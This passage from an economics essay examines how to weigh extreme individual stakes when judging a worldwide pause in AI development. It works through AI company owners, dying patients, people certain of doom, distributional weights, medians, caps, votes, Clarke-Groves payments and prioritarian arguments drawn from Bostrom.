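The owners of AI companies are the most obvious people with extreme stakes. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at its November listing price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) reports that its employees held equity worth over $270 billion at the end of the first day's trading. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion the same month, according to UNN's *AI giant OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Elon Musk's SpaceX absorbed his AI company xAI in February, and Forbes put his fortune at $904.6 billion on 3 December, according to the Russian business outlet Инк (2026). If all 8 billion people on Earth would pay $100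 each for a pause, the total would be $800 billion, which is less than Musk's fortune.

Owners would lose far less than their whole fortunes in a pause, though. If investors discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, delaying all of a company's profits by a year lowers its value by about 9 per cent. Anthropic's listing price implied a value of $1.5 trillion, so its owners would lose around $136 billion. At a VSL of $10 million, Americans would gain as much from a cut of 0.004 percentage points in the risk of an AI catastrophe. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI lost their entire value, a cut of 0.08 percentage points would offset the loss. In a national or global analysis, the owners' losses are therefore much less likely to determine the total than the investor's are in the example. The owners have far more influence over the decision itself, because they control the companies.

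People close to death have extreme stakes of a different kind, because some of them could lose decades of life if there were a one-year worldwide delay. They also far outnumber the owners.

People at the other extreme feel certain of doom. Bostrom cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Someone who shares their view and expects a pause to work might offer nearly everything she owns to get one.

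These stakes are extreme for different reasons. The investor has a lot of money, the person who won't accept any amount of money has an unusual preference or moral view, and the person certain of doom has an unusual belief. An analyst who treats all three alike will probably make the wrong correction.

### When the stake comes from wealth

A loss of $5 million may matter less to a very rich investor than a loss of $50,000 would to a nurse. Distributional weights allow for this by making a richer person's dollars count for less. The usual weight is

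(average consumption ÷ the person's own consumption)^θ

where θ is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's models. Suppose the 990 people each consume $50,000 a year, the employees $200,000 and the investor $5 million, and treat $50,000 as the average. With θ at 1, the employees' dollars count for a quarter as much as other people's and the investor's for a hundredth. The total becomes

$1,980,000 − $225,000 − $50,000 = $1,705,000

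and the pause passes. It passes at any θ above about 0.28, which is lower than almost any value economists use. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4, since revoked, suggested 1.4.

The main objection to weights is that they can make very wasteful policies pass. If the investor's dollar counts for one cent, a policy that costs him $90 and gives an average person $1 passes. A tax could transfer the money with much less waste. In the example, the government could let development continue, tax the investor and the employees $1.98 million, and give each of the 990 people $2,000. The 990 would be as well off as under the pause, and the other ten would be better off. This supports the tax, but it gives little reason to ignore the 990 if nobody intends to collect it.

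Income weights also don't limit how much poor outliers affect the total. They increase the stake of a dying patient with a low income, which may well be right. An infinite demand also remains infinite under any positive weight.

A simpler correction is to use one VSL for everyone. Jones values every American life at $10 million, so a billionaire's safety counts the same as a cleaner's. In the example, a 0.02-percentage-point cut in anyone's risk of death is then worth $2,000. This also solves the problem of the man who would accept no sum, because his safety counts for $2,000 too, whether or not he agrees. But a VSL applies only to risks of death, so the investor still loses $5 million and the pause still fails by $3.92 million.

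### When the stake comes from a belief

Suppose ten of the 990 people feel sure, perhaps wrongly, that AI will kill everyone without a pause, and each would give up $400,000 in savings to get one. The other 980 still offer $2,000 each. Because of the ten large offers, the pause now passes the cost-benefit test by $60,000.

The economist Paul Portney posed this problem in 1992 with an imaginary town whose residents would pay to remove a contaminant that scientists consider harmless. One answer is that the government should respect their wishes, since fear is unpleasant even when it is groundless. The other is that the residents want to be safe, and spending their money to remove the contaminant doesn't make them safer. The second answer seems better for deciding how much a policy reduces risk, though the fear can count as a separate, smaller harm.

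To follow it, the analyst keeps the value people place on their lives and replaces their probabilities with her own. If she thinks the pause lowers everyone's risk by 0.02 points, each of the ten has a stake of around $2,000, and the pause fails again by $3.92 million. This is harder to defend for AI than for the contaminant because experts disagree about the risk from AI, so the analyst shouldn't simply assume the ten are mistaken. She can include their estimate when she averages the estimates of the risk, but she shouldn't then count it a second time through the sums they offer.

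The same correction applies to the investor, whose $5 million loss also depends partly on beliefs. Correcting only other people's fears about AI would bias the total against the pause. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so its share price depends on profits that investors expect later. Those expectations can change quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a price of roughly $82 in late November and above $110 a week later, an increase that would have made the co-founders about $50 billion richer. If the analyst thinks the investor's shares are worth a fifth of their market price, his loss is $1 million and the pause passes the cost-benefit test by $80,000.

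### When the stake comes from a preference

Survey researchers often leave out "protest answers", which come from people who reject the question instead of naming a value. In the example, leaving out the man who would accept no sum makes the pause fail the cost-benefit test again. But leaving someone out of a survey sample amounts to assuming he is like the average person who answered. The researchers would be treating this man as if he would accept $2,000, even though he told them no sum would be enough.

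The error may be small if one respondent in a thousand refuses. It is much larger if half refuse, as they did in the Australian survey when offered longer lives in exchange for a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. A follow-up question about everyday risks would help analysts interpret these refusals. If someone who refuses any sum accepts the same risk when driving to work, the refusal is probably a claim about rights, and the analyst should report it as one instead of trying to estimate a sum that person would accept.

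Another remedy is to score each person's welfare from 0 for their worst available option to 1 for their best, so nobody can outweigh anyone else, however strongly they feel. With only two options, this gives the same result as a vote, so the pause wins by 990 to 10, and a gain worth $2,000 counts as much as the loss of a life. The scores also depend on which options are on the list. Adding a permanent ban that would cost the investor $50 million shrinks his loss from the pause from 1 to 0.1, though the pause would still cost him $5 million.

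A scale with fixed endpoints avoids this problem. If 0 means death and 1 means an excellent life, a slight gain in safety counts as slight, and a dying patient still has a large stake. But somebody has to decide what counts as an excellent life, and the scale has no room for the view that some fates are worse than death.

### Medians, trimming, caps and votes

Some remedies limit the influence of outliers regardless of why their stakes are so large. The simplest is to use the median, the stake of the person in the middle. In the example, the median is a gain of $2,000, so the pause passes.

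*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case in which the mean and the median differ greatly. In March 2026, the researchers asked American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a payment, which was drawn at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the answers to estimate how many users would refuse each amount. The median user would accept about $11, but the mean amount required was $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives a yearly benefit of $172 billion. Using the median would give about $16 billion.

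Even the mean depends on a cap. The researchers stopped counting at $500, their highest offer, which 12 per cent of respondents turned down. They describe this as cautious. In fact, the mean and median they report imply a curve that falls so slowly that a cap of $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200, and without a cap the mean would be infinite. (None of these figures is the cost of a pause in training, which would leave today's chatbots running.)

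A median describes the typical person well, but it is a poor guide to whether the winners could compensate the losers, which depends on the total. If 501 people each gained a dollar from a policy that killed the other 499, the median would be a gain of one dollar.

Trimming leaves out the most extreme stakes at each end. In the example, trimming 1 per cent from each end removes ten supporters of the pause and all ten opponents, so the pause passes by $1.96 million. In a real analysis, the same method would be seriously misleading. If AI would end all deaths on arrival, the 0.76 per cent of people who died during a year's delay would have the largest losses. Trimming the largest 1 per cent of losses would exclude all of these people, and the delay would appear to cost almost nothing.

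A cap keeps everyone in the total but limits how much each stake can count. The pause passes by $80,000 with a cap of $1 million and fails by $920,000 with a cap of $2 million. Neither cap has a special justification, so an analyst who chooses one after seeing the data can decide whether the pause passes.

The last remedy is a vote, which the pause would win easily in the example and perhaps in the United States. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place, and 16 per cent opposed it. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Support in the Verasight survey was also fairly intense, with 36 per cent strongly in favour and only about 5 per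 cent strongly opposed.

With a vote, such as the majority consent Häggström asks for, neither the investor nor the man who would refuse any sum of money can decide for everyone. But a majority can vote for a small gain that ruins a few people.

The table applies each remedy to the original example and then to a version in which one of the 990 people would not accept any amount of money to bear the risk.

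| Remedy | Original example | One person accepts no sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pause fails by $3.92 million | Pause passes at any cost |
| Distributional weights, θ = 1 | Passes by $1.71 million | Passes at any cost |
| One VSL for everyone | Fails by $3.92 million | Fails by $3.92 million |
| Leaving out protest answers | Fails by $3.92 million | Fails by $3.92 million |
| Equal-range scales | Passes, 990 to 10 | Passes, 990 to 10 |
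| Median | Passes | Passes |
| Trimming 1% at each end | Passes by $1.96 million | Passes by $1.96 million |
| Cap of $1 million | Passes by $80,000 | Passes by $1.08 million |
| Cap of $2 million | Fails by $920,000 | Passes by $1.08 million |
| Vote | Passes, 990 to 10 | Passes, 990 to 10 |

The number of tests a pause passes is only weak support for it, because medians, trimming and votes favour whichever side has more people. If 990 customers each stood to gain $2,000 from a faster launch that would kill ten bystanders, the launch would pass the same tests.

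### Making people pay for exaggeration

People have a reason to overstate their stakes when nobody checks. An investor who would lose $500,000 can claim $5 million, and a campaigner who would accept $10,000 to bear a risk can say that no amount is enough. But surprising answers aren't always tactical. Bostrom lists other reasons why what people say they want may differ from what is good for them. They may have different beliefs about AI, care about a grandchild, want profit or glory for themselves, misunderstand their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

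In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised a payment rule that removes the incentive to lie about one's stake. Everyone reports a stake, and the option with the larger total wins. Anyone whose report changed the result then pays what the change cost everybody else.

In the example, the other 999 people would together gain $1.08 million from the pause. The investor's report stops it, so he pays $1.08 million. If the pause would really have cost him $5 million, he is still $3.92 million better off than he would have been under it. If his true stake is only $500,000, claiming $5 million costs him $580,000 more than the pause would have. He also has no reason to understate his stake, because the payment depends only on other people's reports. Nobody else pays, because no other single report would have changed the result.

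The rule has serious limits. The payment can't go to the 990 people who lost the pause, because they would then have a reason to misstate their own claims to raise it. The rule also fails when people collude. If two employees each claim a loss of $10 million, and either claim alone would stop the pause, neither employee changes the result, so neither pays. A regulator could run such a scheme far more easily for a dozen AI companies than for 8 billion people, but collusion would also be much easier in so small a group.

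The rule also fails to correct for honest mistakes. Each of the ten people certain of doom would change the result and would willingly pay $340,000 to do so. The man who would accept no sum could block development only by paying $3.92 million, which he presumably doesn't have. Because the rule considers what he can pay instead of what he would accept, it takes away his entitlement even though no one has argued against it.

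### Should the worse off count for more?

Distributional weights usually reflect that an extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Prioritarians also give more weight to a benefit of the same size when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching AI earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if AI goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

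Suppose a launch has a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 20 years to each life. A woman of 75 with ten years left gains eight years on average, while a man of 25 with 60 years left loses 12. The launch is a net loss of four years if their years count equally, but a net gain of four if hers count double because she has so little time left.

The case for an earlier launch depends on what makes someone worse off. Bostrom rejects the idea that the young are worse off because they have lived fewer years so far. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and the only dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he is younger. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, he expects people now around 80 to have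 the shortest total lives, since children will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most. Comparing total lifespans would therefore still favour an earlier launch there. He leaves the answer open for poor countries, where many infants die.

Bostrom says that people in poor countries have somewhat fewer years of life left to lose, on average, than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

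The "full cup" view reverses his conclusion. If a life is complete at about 70, the woman of 75 neither gains nor loses from a launch. The man of 25 still needs 45 years, so with a 40 per cent risk of death he loses an expected 18 of them, and extra years after 70 don't offset that loss. He is also the worse off of the two on this view, so giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for waiting. Bostrom rejects the view but accepts that it would make the best launch date significantly later.

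One can also resist the priority argument without relying on the full cup. Bostrom judges who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence, but a prioritarian could look instead at how people's lives actually turn out. The worst-off person in any of these futures is then a small child who dies in an AI catastrophe after five years of life, far worse off than any 80-year-old who dies waiting for a cure. Anyone who gives priority to preventing such outcomes has a strong reason to wait while the risk is falling, even if waiting is somewhat worse for the old.

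### When an extreme stake should count in full

Trimming was designed to remove errors, such as an extra zero typed by a respondent. Trimming real losses makes the total too low. An insurer that ignored the largest 1 per cent of claims would underestimate its costs and soon go bankrupt, because the few houses that burn down account for much of what it pays.

Suppose a patient takes the investor's place in the example, and the pause gives him an extra 50 per cent chance of dying before a cure arrives. At a VSL of $10 million, his stake is also $5 million, and the pause again fails by $3.92 million. This time the result reflects deaths rather than wealth, because the pause prevents about 0.2 expected deaths among the 990 people and causes 0.5 in the patient alone. Distributional weights don't reverse the result if he earns what the others do, and neither does correcting beliefs if the doctors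 are right. Trimming his stake would reverse it, but the analyst would then approve a pause that causes more expected deaths than it prevents.

It helps to restate a large stake in years of life or another unit of welfare. A patient's stake stays large, while a rich enough investor's shrinks to very little. A stake that depends on a forecast, whether of profits or catastrophe, should change when the forecast does. A person's refusal to accept money for a risk is more credible if they also turn down similar risks elsewhere.

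Supporters of a pause also have reason to be careful with trimming, because an AI catastrophe is itself an extreme loss with a fairly low probability. A method that discards improbable extremes would discard the catastrophe first. An analyst who keeps extinction in the total can hardly justify removing the patient as an outlier.
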